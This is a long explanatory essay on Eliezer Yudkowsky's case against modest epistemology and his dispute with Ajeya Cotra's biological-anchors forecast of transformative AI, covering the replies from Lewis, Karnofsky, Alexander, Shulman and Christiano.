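# Yudkowsky against modest epistemology and biological anchors

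## Inadequate Equilibria and the case against modest epistemology

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Since about 2010 he has argued with economists, forecasters and philanthropists about how far people should trust their own analysis when it conflicts with the record of similar cases or with everybody else's opinion. In 2021 he applied that argument to a report by Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, which tried to estimate when AI as consequential as the industrial revolution would arrive.

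Suppose a couple want to know how long their new kitchen will take. They could list the jobs, guess a time for each and add them up, which might give six weeks. Forecasters call this the inside view. The couple could instead ask ten neighbours who have had kitchens fitted, learn that the work usually took three months, and plan for that. This is the outside view, which estimates an outcome from how similar past cases turned out. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, and the usual time of three months is the base rate.

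Experiments favour estimating from how long similar tasks have taken. In one, people who described where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. In another, Japanese students expected to complete their essays ten days early and completed them one day early. When researchers asked about previous essays, the students correctly said they had finished those one day early.

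Yudkowsky accepts these results. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), a post on the group blog LessWrong, he explains that they hold because a student's next essay closely resembles many earlier ones. Self-improving AI has no such set of similar past cases, so people can pick whichever reference class suits them, which he calls "reference class tennis". One LessWrong user had classed the idea with prophecies of a new world, which by his count have never come true. The economist Robin Hanson had classed it with the great accelerations of the past, from animal brains through human hunters and farming to industry, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky would have chosen the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Only the event itself could show who had chosen well. He objected most to people using the label "outside view" to declare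 the evidence complete, because data about homework do not show that nobody should think about the inner workings of a self-improving machine.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments for years and was hardly trying to halt the conversation. He also thought the two views differ by degree. In his account, an outside view uses abstractions that are close to the surface of things and have a known record of usefulness, while an inside view uses deeper abstractions and longer chains of inference, and so needs more care. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to close off debate, but he did not answer the worry about long chains of inference, which also lack a record of past successes.

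### Who pays for a mistake

Seven years later Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a short book, *Inadequate Equilibria*. In his admiring *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the book's question as when, if ever, a person can rationally act as if they know better than the leading experts. Yudkowsky uses the term "modest epistemology" for a family of views on which the answer is almost never. On these views, people should put little weight on their own reasoning when it departs from what others, or people in their position, generally believe. His extreme example is the software developer Hal Finney, who proposed to adopt the average opinion of humanity on most issues unless he found very good reasons not to.

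Yudkowsky's alternative starts from incentives. A $20 bill on a quiet street may well be real, but one that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake or glued down. An apparent error in a short-term share price is like the bill in the station. Funds hire people with physics doctorates, pay them extra for beating a benchmark and soon find out whether they were right. Anyone who spots an error can trade on it without permission, and the trade corrects the price. Yudkowsky therefore defers completely to the market on short-term share prices. He writes that neither he nor his reader can predict a 5% move in Microsoft's shares over the next two months.

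Yudkowsky had come to believe that the Bank of Japan was creating far too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars in lost output. When a friend asked how a non-economist could claim to know this, he replied that neither the bank's governors nor outside investors had a financial incentive to correct the mistake. The governors earn no bonus when Japan grows. An outsider who sees the error cannot profit by betting against Japanese shares, because traders have seen it too and prices already reflect it, and the bet would not change the policy anyway. An error like this can therefore last for years even when many people see it. Soon after the exchange, a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports real growth of 2.3% immediately afterwards, where the earlier trend had been downward.

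The Bank of Japan is not a great example. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Yudkowsky posted the chapters, pointed out that output per working-age adult in Japan grew by 1.4% a year between 1992 and 2007, compared with 2.0% in the United States, and that unemployment never passed 5.6%. One burst of growth after one change of policy is also weak evidence that the earlier policy was a mistake. A more awkward problem, raised by another commenter, is that Yudkowsky had not found the bank's error himself. He had believed economics bloggers such as Scott Sumner, partly because he had watched bloggers of this kind predict well. Someone who never looked at the economics and just backed the economists with the better record would have reached the same verdict. The case shows that a prestigious institution can be wrong for mundane structural reasons, but it isn't evidence that immodest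 reasoning works better than modest reasoning.

Yudkowsky's wife suffered from severe seasonal depression. An hour a day in front of a medical lightbox had not helped, but a stay in sunny Chile had. He reasoned that she needed more light and hung 130 LED bulbs in their home, for about $600. He could find no published trial of the idea. Someone following modest epistemology might have taken this as a sign that it doesn't work, but Yudkowsky thought it more likely that no researcher had been rewarded for trying. Her symptoms mostly lifted in the first winter and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. This is one patient without a control, and he says himself that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably. But his argument for trying it depends only on the test being cheap and on there being little reason to think that someone has already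 run it.

So an outsider can neither know better than the share market nor gain from trying. He can know better than the Bank of Japan but gain nothing from it, and with the bulbs he could both know better and gain. Yudkowsky thinks cases like the last are rare. He estimates that a person can improve substantially on civilisation's knowledge between zero and two times in a lifetime, after years of work, and can perhaps once a year put together something better for private use from other people's neglected ideas. Far more often, the task is to pick a side in a dispute between experts, which he compares to guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race rather than winning it oneself. He also reports his own failures, including losing $25 betting against the Higgs boson and designing a diet drink that failed to control his weight.

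### Aumann's theorem and Rule M

The chapter "Against Modest Epistemology" also responds to a more mathematical defence of modesty. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved a theorem about two ideally rational people who start from the same probabilities and then learn different things. Suppose the first now gives an event A probability p and the second gives it q, and that these figures are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows both, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Then p = q. To prove this, let E be what is common knowledge between them. Whatever the first person might have learned privately, consistent with E, she would give A probability p, so averaging over those possibilities yields P(A | E) = p. The same reasoning about the second person yields P(A | E) = q.

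Tyler Cowen and Hanson extended the result to less perfect reasoners. If two honest people with the same starting probabilities understand each other fully and still disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake. It does not follow that people who disagree should meet in the middle, though the inference is tempting.

Yudkowsky denies that this follows. Aumann's reasoners don't aim at agreement. Each responds to all the evidence, including the other's opinion, and they end up agreeing as a result. Yudkowsky compares this to an all-knowing being, who would hold nearly every belief with a probability close to 0 or 1, though nobody becomes more knowledgeable by pushing their beliefs to the extremes. The reasoners also don't generally agree on the midpoint between their opinions. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each then sees a separate, independent piece of evidence that moves them to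 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Their average is 70%, but someone who saw both pieces would multiply the odds, get 49 to 9, and believe the claim at about 84%.

Yudkowsky does defer to particular people. He once spent two months writing a script for teaching others to ignore sunk costs, against the advice of his colleague Anna Salamon, who wanted to improvise a class and see what happened. The script failed, and because she had heard his reasons in full before disagreeing, he concluded that she was at least as good as he was at deciding whose judgement to trust. He became slow to contradict her. Under any rule based on visible reputation, he would have favoured his own view over hers, since he had the more impressive record as a teacher of rationality at the time.

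The book then attacks the outside view itself. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) calls the book, among other things, a "self-conscious defense of the author's own arrogance". In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *Scott Alexander on Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Alexander defines the outside view as noticing that you feel right although most people in the same situation are wrong, and rejecting the feeling. The reference class is now people who feel sure of themselves, not kitchens. Yudkowsky complains that modest reasoners take experiments on holiday shoppers, add the Dunning–Kruger effect (poor performers tend to overrate themselves), and conclude that people should throw away most of what they know about their own methods.

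Yudkowsky states the principle as Rule M. Let X be a broad class of beliefs, such as "my way of reasoning is better than average", with subclasses X1 (because I follow the Bible), X2 (because I follow Mohammed) and X3 (because I use Bayes's rule). People in X are wrong at an average rate F = P(error | X), which is the weighted average of P(error | X1), P(error | X2) and so on. Rule M requires a person in X3 to use F as their own error rate, without considering how often people in X3 are wrong. Under ordinary probability theory, someone who knows they are in X3 should use P(error | X3).

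Yudkowsky draws out absurd consequences of modesty to argue against it. People spend about a third of their lives asleep, and dreamers commonly believe that they are awake. Someone who conditions only on believing they are awake should therefore put the chance that they are dreaming at around 33%. Yudkowsky also asked a man who defended modesty why he didn't believe in God when most people do. The man replied, "Just no." Yudkowsky argues that anyone who can answer this way has taken their own reasoning at face value somewhere, and so can't forbid others to do the same merely because a crackpot might use the same words.

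This argument refutes Rule M, but it doesn't resolve the kitchen example. The couple's detailed plan is information too, and the experiments suggest that such plans make people more optimistic without making them more accurate. Yudkowsky's reductios can't show whether finer detail improves a particular forecast, which has to be checked case by case. A 2017 review on the blog Bayesian Investor, *Inadequate Equilibria*, similarly calls his complaints about misuse of the outside view legitimate but says he goes "a bit overboard" in attacking it.

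### Pat Modesto does the sums

After arguing that modesty is false and poor probability theory, Yudkowsky offers two explanations for why clever people like it. One is "anxious underconfidence", a fear of public failure so strong that people don't try even when trying would take little effort. The other is status regulation, a reflex to criticize anyone who reaches for more status than they already have. His main evidence is that ambitious plans draw loud charges of overconfidence, while people who aim too low face no matching charge of underconfidence, though the two errors are equally bad.

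This is the least well-supported part of the book. It rests on Yudkowsky's own conversations, and he says he does not feel the status emotion he is describing. A commenter used simple arithmetic to make the opposite observation. If half of a population is 90% sure of a claim and the other half is 90% sure it is false, they are right half the time on average, so they are badly overconfident. Each observation could be true of a different group, and Yudkowsky does say that internet commenters are often overconfident.

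Yudkowsky (2017) presents the theory as a dialogue in *Hero Licensing*, set in 2010, when he was starting *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction meant to show readers what rational thinking feels like from the inside. A stranger from 2014 says the story will become the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on its site, receive at least 15 million page views, and bring a mathematics Olympiad medallist to MIRI's workshops. The younger Yudkowsky gives an outcome at least that good a 10% chance. Pat Modesto, a fan-fiction reader who favours reference classes, gives it 0.1% and considers that generous.

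Pat calculates Yudkowsky's chance of success step by step. He starts with 500,000 stories and assumes that nine in ten are rubbish and nine in ten of the rest are uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious rivals. He then supposes that Yudkowsky's story would be in the top tenth of those. Only one of those 500 stories can be the best, so Pat puts the chance at 1 in 500, then lowers it to 1 in 1,000 to allow for better writers on other sites. Yudkowsky has no such derivation for his own estimate, which he bases on the bets he would be willing to make. He would happily stake $1 to win $20 on success, but would get nervous staking $1 to win only $4. The geometric mean of 20 and 4 is about 9, and odds of 9 to 1 against give a probability of 10%.

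Pat then makes a second estimate by multiplying probabilities. He grants an 80% chance that Yudkowsky stays enthusiastic, 50% that he writes fast enough, 25% that the story comes out as well as he imagines, and 50% that he learns quickly enough on the way. The product is 5%, before Pat has considered how readers will react. Yudkowsky objects that the factors depend on one another, that a project can survive the failure of one of them, and that anybody can drive a product towards zero by adding factors. These objections are correct, but the 5% is also fifty times Pat's first estimate, which suggests that the first estimate was not very firm.

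Pat's ratings of other authors show where he and Yudkowsky disagree. He gives Nonjon, a respected name in the fan community, a 1 in 10 chance, and the novelist Neil Gaiman 2 in 3. So Pat will depart from the base rate, but only for evidence that a third party can check. Yudkowsky's evidence was private: he had read the leading stories and knew what he planned to write. Pat answers that physics cranks also have convictions they can't communicate. Yudkowsky replies that failing to persuade a sceptic is no evidence about a project if good projects also fail to persuade him. The stranger suspects that Pat bases his probabilities simply on how respectable each author is. Humbali later plays Pat's part in the 2021 essay on AI forecasts.

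The story did succeed on the scale that the stranger describes, though a reader later noted that another story, *Rebuilding*, had overtaken it in reviews. Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, about a conversation that never took place, and he picked the project knowing how it had turned out. The outcome therefore favors his number over Pat's by less than the hundred to one that a naive comparison gives. A fair test would need a list, made in advance, of everything he gave a one-in-ten chance.

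### Gregory Lewis and the modesty that survives

The most serious defence of modest epistemology, Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), came out while Yudkowsky was still posting chapters. Lewis argues that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any other person who is equally well placed to judge. He imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are exact equals in judgement and have shared every consideration about whether a tree is an oak. Adam still puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. A bystander who knows only this should say 0.6. Adam and Beatrice know everything the bystander knows about their reliability, so they should say 0.6 too. If Adam then moves back towards 0.8 because of how he reads the leaves, he counts that evidence twice.

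The 84% calculation above doesn't apply to this case, because Adam and Beatrice have no separate evidence left to combine. Lewis also appeals to the wisdom of crowds, and that argument does require people's errors to be independent. If they are independent and centred on the truth, averaging n guesses cuts the expected error by a factor of √n, which is about three for ten people and ten for a hundred. People who copy each other's errors gain much less, as Lewis acknowledges.

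Lewis responds to Yudkowsky's reasoning from incentives by asking, "How are you better?" If experts have bad incentives, they are worse than they could be, but they may still be better than you. A drug company wants favourable results whatever the truth, but favourable results are easier to get when the drug works. An amateur who accuses economists of political bias probably has political views of his own. This is a good objection to anyone who concludes "I can do better" just because "the system is broken". It is weaker against the light bulb example, where no expert had given an opinion and the test cost $600.

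Lewis also doubts the record of successful contrarians. He thinks the best of them resemble an "epistemic venture capitalist", right more often than chance but wrong more often than not. Yudkowsky's view is closer to this than it sounds, because a 10% chance of success is a venture capitalist's bet, and the younger Yudkowsky in the dialogue expects to fail. Lewis wants people to keep working out unpopular ideas, but he asks them to hold two credences, one "by my lights" to announce and argue for, and one "all things considered" to act on. Keeping them separate also matters for the group. A later commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* described unpublished simulations in which people guess a cow's weight in turn, each announcing D × (the crowd's average so far) + (1 − D) × (their own observation). The larger D is, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight. This result supports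 Lewis's earlier advice not to announce deferential guesses.

Lewis points out a problem with his own position. Most philosophers who study disagreement reject views as deferential as his, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and stop being modest. His fix is "Be modest, save for meta-epistemic norms about modesty itself". He also grants that choosing the experts takes judgement about the subject. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would have dismissed the idea of a bomb many orders of magnitude stronger than any before, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would not have. One had to recognise that the question was about physics to know which group to ask. Both concessions grant what Yudkowsky wanted from "just no", which is that everybody relies on their own reasoning at some level.

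But Lewis's rule differs from Rule M because he chooses his peers by intelligence, knowledge and track record, so he can say that a dreamer is no peer of someone awake. He also doesn't say "just no" about God. When the researcher Carl Shulman pressed him for probabilities, he put theism at 0.1 and the resurrection of Jesus at 0.005, discounting popular belief because believers don't form it independently. His figure for theism isn't the planetary average that Yudkowsky said modesty required. When Lewis posted the essay on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, a commenter worried about the opposite confusion, that readers would take Lewis's strong thesis for the only thing Yudkowsky meant by modesty.

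A reader of "Against Modest Epistemology" on LessWrong described a milder position that the chapter's arguments don't refute. Real advocates of modesty, he wrote, don't recommend it in general. They think that certain people should distrust themselves on certain kinds of question. They can hold that opinion confidently, because the question of where modesty applies isn't one of those kinds, so no reductio works against them. Evidence about particular fields could change their minds, and he thought the earlier chapters, on central banks and medicine, were useful because they supplied it.

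Yudkowsky refutes modesty as a universal rule, including the demand to judge oneself only by the broadest class one belongs to and the idea that Aumann's theorem obliges people to split their differences. His argument leaves local modesty intact, and he practises it himself towards share prices and Anna Salamon. A good part of Lewis's case also still holds. It makes sense to ask, before overruling people who know the same arguments, what reason there is to trust one's own reading of them over theirs. How often the answer should be "none" depends on track records, and neither man supplied one. Lewis reported an impression of contrarians he had watched, and Yudkowsky told stories. A commenter invited Yudkowsky to enter one of the forecasting tournaments run with American intelligence funding, where careful averages of many forecasters beat almost every individual. Others replied that the same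 tournaments had identified people who outperform the typical participant year after year, roughly as Yudkowsky would have predicted.

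## The biological anchors report and the argument that brains cannot date AI

Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, is a foundation in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good per dollar. It is now called Coefficient Giving, and the Longterm Wiki lists her report under that name. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) puts the foundation's wealth at about $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety, so its view of when AI would arrive mattered. Cotra finished the report, a 169-page draft usually called Bio Anchors, in 2020. She posted it as four Google documents, asked readers not to share the charts widely, and noted that it did not represent the foundation's official view.

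### From a brain to a date

Cotra calls AI as consequential as the industrial revolution "transformative AI". In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she explained that she forecast its arrival using a proxy, the computation needed to train a single model that would bring about such a change if people ran many copies of it. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. She guessed how many FLOP the training would take with 2020 methods, lowered that number for later years to account for better algorithms, and looked for the year when somebody could afford the training.

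The guess begins with the brain. It has roughly 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing does about one FLOP of work, which makes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra multiplies this by ten, because she thinks 2020 designs are somewhat worse than nature's. She then estimates the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Existing networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she thinks 0.1 to 10 inputs a second would match the speed at which people read, talk and react. A model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She centres her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴. The training cost follows from a formula:

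training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the 10¹⁶ FLOP that the model spends per subjective second. A subjective second is roughly the work a person does in a second. H is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds the model must act before it learns how well it did. K × P^α is the number of stretches of that length that a model with P parameters needs, with K and α estimated from earlier networks. The horizon is Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning grammatical English gets feedback at nearly every word, while one learning to run a company might wait years. Her median estimates range from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to about 10³⁸ for long ones. Dividing even 10³¹ by F gives 10¹⁵ subjective seconds, or some thirty million years of experience.

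Three more anchors use other biological quantities. The first is the computation a brain does during childhood and adolescence. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, that is 10²⁴ FLOP, though Cotra's median for this anchor is much higher. For the evolution anchor, she multiplies the 10¹⁶ seconds that animals with neurons have existed by 10²⁰ animals alive at a time and 10⁵ FLOP per second for each, assuming that nearly all of them are tiny worms. For the genome anchor, she assumes that a model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸, but has to learn over a long horizon.

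| Anchor | Median training FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (minutes or less) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (hours) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (years) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights on the six anchors add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six are too low, according to a summary by the research group Epoch AI.

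Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the required computation every 2 to 3 years and that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, starting from $1 for 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. She also assumed that the largest training budget reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of GDP. A model that needs 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms would have cost $10¹⁶ that year, far more money than exists. By 2040, eight halvings from algorithms (at 2.5 years each) and eight from prices reduce the cost 65,536-fold, to about $150 billion. The budget by then is about $180 billion, so it first covers the cost shortly before 2040.

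Cotra did this with probability distributions instead of single figures, and she put most of the probability on requirements above 10³³. She got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky rounds the median to 2050 and some accounts give 2053, but the distribution is so wide that these differences don't matter in practice.

Alexander found it suspicious that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050 when their estimates of the computation required differ so much. Exponential growth explains part of this. While all three trends hold, a tenfold error in the training requirement moves the date by only about two and a half years, or four once spending reaches its ceiling. Alexander also tested different inputs, giving more weight to the lifetime anchor, cutting the spending ceiling to 0.1% of GDP, and assuming slower economic growth,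 a slower fall in prices and faster algorithmic progress. The median moved to about 2065. But some of these changes offset others, so the modest shift doesn't show that each assumption has little effect.

### Hardware, knowledge and the exchange rate between them

Yudkowsky replied with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), another dialogue, in which he writes both his own lines and those of a character called OpenPhil. He argues that AI arrives when people have enough computing power to build it with what they know about building minds. In symbols, this is the first year when h(t) ≥ r(k(t)), where h(t) is the computing power available in year t, k(t) is the state of knowledge, and r(k) is the computing power required with that knowledge. Only h follows a regular trend. Nobody has a sensible unit for k, and the brain is evidence only of how much computing power evolution needed, using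 methods very unlike an engineer's. Yudkowsky thinks this is why the roboticist Hans Moravec could predict supercomputer speeds almost perfectly in 1988 and still be wrong that AI would arrive in 2010.

He illustrates the gap with a joke law on which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could date the end of the world without knowing today's minimum. Alexander has a Victorian version. A scientist notices that the moon travels through space, extrapolates the growth of ships until they are as big as the moon, and predicts spaceships in 2052. (Alexander fudged the numbers to land there.)

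Computation differs from ship size, though, because it can substitute for knowledge. With enough of it, a program could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, and people who knew nothing about minds could rerun evolution until it produced something intelligent. On this view, which Alexander draws from Cotra's report, knowledge reduces the computation needed for something that is already possible, and her term for algorithmic progress covers that reduction. So Cotra does estimate r and how fast it falls, and Yudkowsky must be objecting that her estimates are worthless.

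Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on hardware in a comment on the essay. He wrote that computation had grown by many orders of magnitude, but the human labour going into AI by only a few. More computation also makes researchers more productive, since they can run more experiments. He argued that hardware had contributed more of the progress on plausible ways of dividing the credit, so a forecaster should model computation, labour and time but give computation "pride of place". The researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that a constant supply of labour doesn't mean constant algorithms, because researchers who keep working keep making discoveries. Knowledge can therefore grow fast even when labour grows slowly. Shulman's argument is a good reason to track h carefully, but it doesn't give a value for r.

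### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky thinks that predicting when AI will arrive from the brain's computation is the same mistake as predicting it from the brain's energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The energy comparison looks silly because people know how differently neurons and transistors use energy. They know far less about how a brain uses computation, and nothing about how the first human-level AI will use it. Yudkowsky argues that two unknown quantities have no reason to match, and that anyone who learned the details of both would find the computation comparison just as silly.

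Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) by listing what would make him take a forecast of AI based on power use seriously. He would need a measure of power that left out waste, and AI would have to improve systematically as it used more power. AI's power use would have to be just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's as AI was just starting to succeed at things like vision and speech. AI would also have to have shown insect-like abilities when it used about as much power as an insect. Finally, there would have to be no better measure available, and he thinks computation is a better measure.

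This is a good answer to the charge that computation is an arbitrary choice. Training networks with more computation had been producing better networks for years, whereas giving a chip more electricity doesn't make it smarter. The insect condition is weaker. Alexander reports that Cotra judged DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program to use about as much computation as a honeybee and to be about as impressive, but he asks what it is supposed to be impressive at.

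He puts more weight on a table by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, which compares natural and artificial devices that do similar jobs. The natural ones usually perform better by a few orders of magnitude. The estimates span five orders of magnitude and change over time. A few decades ago, human solar power was several orders of magnitude worse than nature's, and in a few decades it may be better. The table can also only include devices that people have managed to build, so it probably makes human engineering look better than it is. Still, at Cotra's rates, an error of five orders of magnitude moves the date by 13 to 20 years. That's a big error, but much smaller than you would expect if brains carried no information about the date.

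### The 2006 backtest

Yudkowsky also applied Cotra's assumption about algorithms to the past. If better algorithms halve the required computation every 2 to 3 years, it halved 5 to 7.5 times between 2006 and 2021, falling by a factor of 32 to 181. Yudkowsky uses 50. Methods from 2006 should then be able to match any AI result of 2021 with 50 times the computation. They should also have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players a decade later.

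He finds this absurd, and it is if 2006 methods are taken literally. Researchers then could barely train networks more than a few layers deep, because the signals that adjust the layers vanished or exploded as they passed through the network. The winning entry in 2007 for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the output of 107 models. Its makers had no standard way to get a better answer by putting all that computation into one larger model.

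Cotra replied in the comments that her numbers allow for the invention of better methods. To define the "technical difficulty" of a task in year Y, she imagines that a team about the size of AlphaGo's starts work on it that year. The team has 2 to 5 years and can buy as much computation as it wants at that year's prices, even if this takes more money than exists in the world. The difficulty is the cost of the best plan the team could come up with, and the computing requirement is the amount of computation in that plan. A team starting in 2006 could therefore spend several years inventing better methods, using far more computing power than real researchers had at the time. Cotra thought such a team could have reached GPT-level performance (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models) a couple of years early with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo's level several years early with significantly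 more, though she wasn't sure of the ratio. She called the definition convoluted but said it was the best she could do after about ten hours of thought.

Under this definition, the backtest does not count against her, but the halving rate becomes very hard to check because nobody can give a team unlimited computers and see what happens. Her report also considers, separately from steady improvement, the chance that a breakthrough makes an impossible task feasible. In the same passage, which Alexander later reproduced in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she says that of her four main inputs, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress.

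In chess, people can run old and new programs on the same machine. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with a program from about twenty years later. With the newer software, a team could have won in 1995 using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, or one halving every three and a half years. Newer hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of a thousand. This seems to favour Shulman, but Christiano pointed out that the conclusion reverses if the target is 2015 performance, because the old programs basically can't reach it by scaling up.

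Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that this happens because each algorithm has a range in which more computation improves it, and returns fall steeply beyond that range. In his account, new algorithms help mainly by extending the range. Kosoy saw that this creates a problem for Bio Anchors. If 2020 algorithms were close to the end of their range, a brain-sized network might not perform like a brain, and the cost of training one would be irrelevant. I think she is right that this is the weak spot, because Cotra's neural-network anchors estimate the cost of a future level of performance by scaling up current designs, which is the direction in which the chess comparison fails.

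### A bound that may not be one

Karnofsky concedes much of this. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he writes that people almost certainly won't build transformative AI by the brute-force trial and error whose cost Cotra estimated, and that computation probably isn't the only obstacle. He uses her report to set a soft upper bound, a date by which transformative AI will probably exist, because by the time somebody can afford the brute-force route, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one.

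Cotra projects that by 2060 a developer could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take enormous computation to attempt even once. Karnofsky would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. He normally translates mild surprise into a probability of 60–65%, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks such a claim carries a burden of proof. By 2100 a developer could afford as much computation as all animals in history have done, and he puts the probability of transformative AI by then at two in three. He puts it at 10% or more by 2036.

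Cotra's own reading was less one-sided. In passages that Karnofsky quotes, she expects her model to be too optimistic in the short run, when data or testing could delay progress, and too pessimistic in the long run, when researchers will probably have found another approach. She decides to treat the result as "a rough central estimate". Yudkowsky was therefore responding to her actual position when he attacked 2050 as a median.

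In the dialogue, OpenPhil asks whether the calculation at least gives a soft upper bound on the computation required. Yudkowsky answers that it does so only if the design works, and he suspects that a scaled-up GPT would stall long before human intelligence. Karnofsky responds that a design not too far from GPT, with decades of further innovation, would be a strong contender. He calls a slightly modified version of the assumption "tentative and probably true", whereas Yudkowsky calls the original tentative and probably false.

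OpenPhil then sees a difficulty in Yudkowsky's other claim, that 2050 is predictably too late because researchers will find a method that needs less computation than brute force. If brute force would work, that makes sense, because AI would need at most as much computation as brute force does, and more efficient methods would bring the date forward. But then 2050 is a soft upper bound after all. If brute force wouldn't work, 2050 is no bound, but finding a method that does work could take until 2080, so 2050 isn't predictably too late either. Calling 2050 a soft upper bound is almost the same as calling it predictably too late, since it means that AI will probably come by then. It is hard to deny that while insisting that AI will probably come sooner.

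Yudkowsky grants that there is "some justice to that" and splits his claim in two. The first part is that the biological estimate provides very little information about timing, and the second is that his own model of AI implies earlier dates. The two are consistent, but the case for earlier dates depends on a model that he doesn't spell out. He declines to name a median year and admits only that his behaviour seems to reveal one well before 2050.

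Yudkowsky offers one argument on Cotra's terms, though he calls it a way to help people make the same errors and get a slightly better answer. In 1960, someone with an impossibly large computer might have found that the easiest way to build AI was to rerun evolution, which would take perhaps 10⁴³ operations. Gradient descent, which trains a network through a long series of small corrections, reduced the computation needed by about ten orders of magnitude. Further discoveries should bring it closer to the computation of a single brain. Karnofsky agrees that new approaches may come but wouldn't bet on a new paradigm dominating by 2040, since neural networks had been a leading contender for much of the field's history and deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade.

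Alexander sided mildly with Cotra. He was influenced by Christiano's table and by Shulman's comment, which he paraphrases as "once the compute is ready, the paradigm will appear". He said Cotra's report had changed his mind by an amount other than "literally zero", but he didn't work out how much, because her median was so close to what he already believed from an expert survey and a forecasting site. He was less sure how to adjust for the view of Yudkowsky, who had given him no distribution to move towards, just "a black box with 'EARLY' scrawled on it".

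## Base rates on both sides of the argument

Alexander did not know how far to move towards Yudkowsky's early dates. Yudkowsky ends his essay by considering how far he should move towards Cotra's later ones, and he refuses to move at all. Chris Humbali, a character much like Pat Modesto, argues that he should, appealing to humility and reference classes. But Yudkowsky also holds the failures of earlier forecasters against Cotra, which looks a lot like an appeal to a reference class.

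### Humbali and the later median

Yudkowsky won't name a median year, and the nearest thing to one that Alexander mentions in *Biological Anchors* is a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030. Humbali's argument only requires that the median be earlier than 2050. If it is, Humbali says, Yudkowsky must be putting more probability on each of the coming years than Cotra does, so his distribution is less spread out and has lower entropy. Someone who might be wrong should be less sure, which means spreading the distribution out. Humbali concludes that, to the extent that Yudkowsky doubts his own model, his median should move later, towards Cotra's.

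The step from a later median to a wider spread holds for simple distributions. Suppose AI has the same chance of arriving in every year, provided it hasn't arrived already. The wait then follows an exponential distribution. If the median wait is m years, the chance that AI arrives within t years is

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

and the entropy is 1 + ln(m / ln 2), which grows with m. Counting from 2021, a median of 2030 has an entropy of about 3.6, and a median of 2050 has about 4.7.

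Yudkowsky breaks off to let readers look for the mistake themselves, then asks Humbali about a median of 50,000 years. (Someone might reach that figure by noting that our species has gone at least 50,000 years without building AI and guessing that it will need about as long again.) The entropy is now about 12.2, so this ought to be a very humble forecast. But the chance of AI within the next thousand years is

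P(1,000) = 1 − 2^(−1,000/50,000) = 1 − 2^(−0.02) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4%. Humbali admits that he would call anybody who said this overconfident. He retreats to the claim that a median about 30 years away is as uncertain as a person can realistically be. A later median would mean that AI probably won't come within 30 years, an earlier one that it probably will, and both sound overconfident to him. He could have said the same about 10 years or 300.

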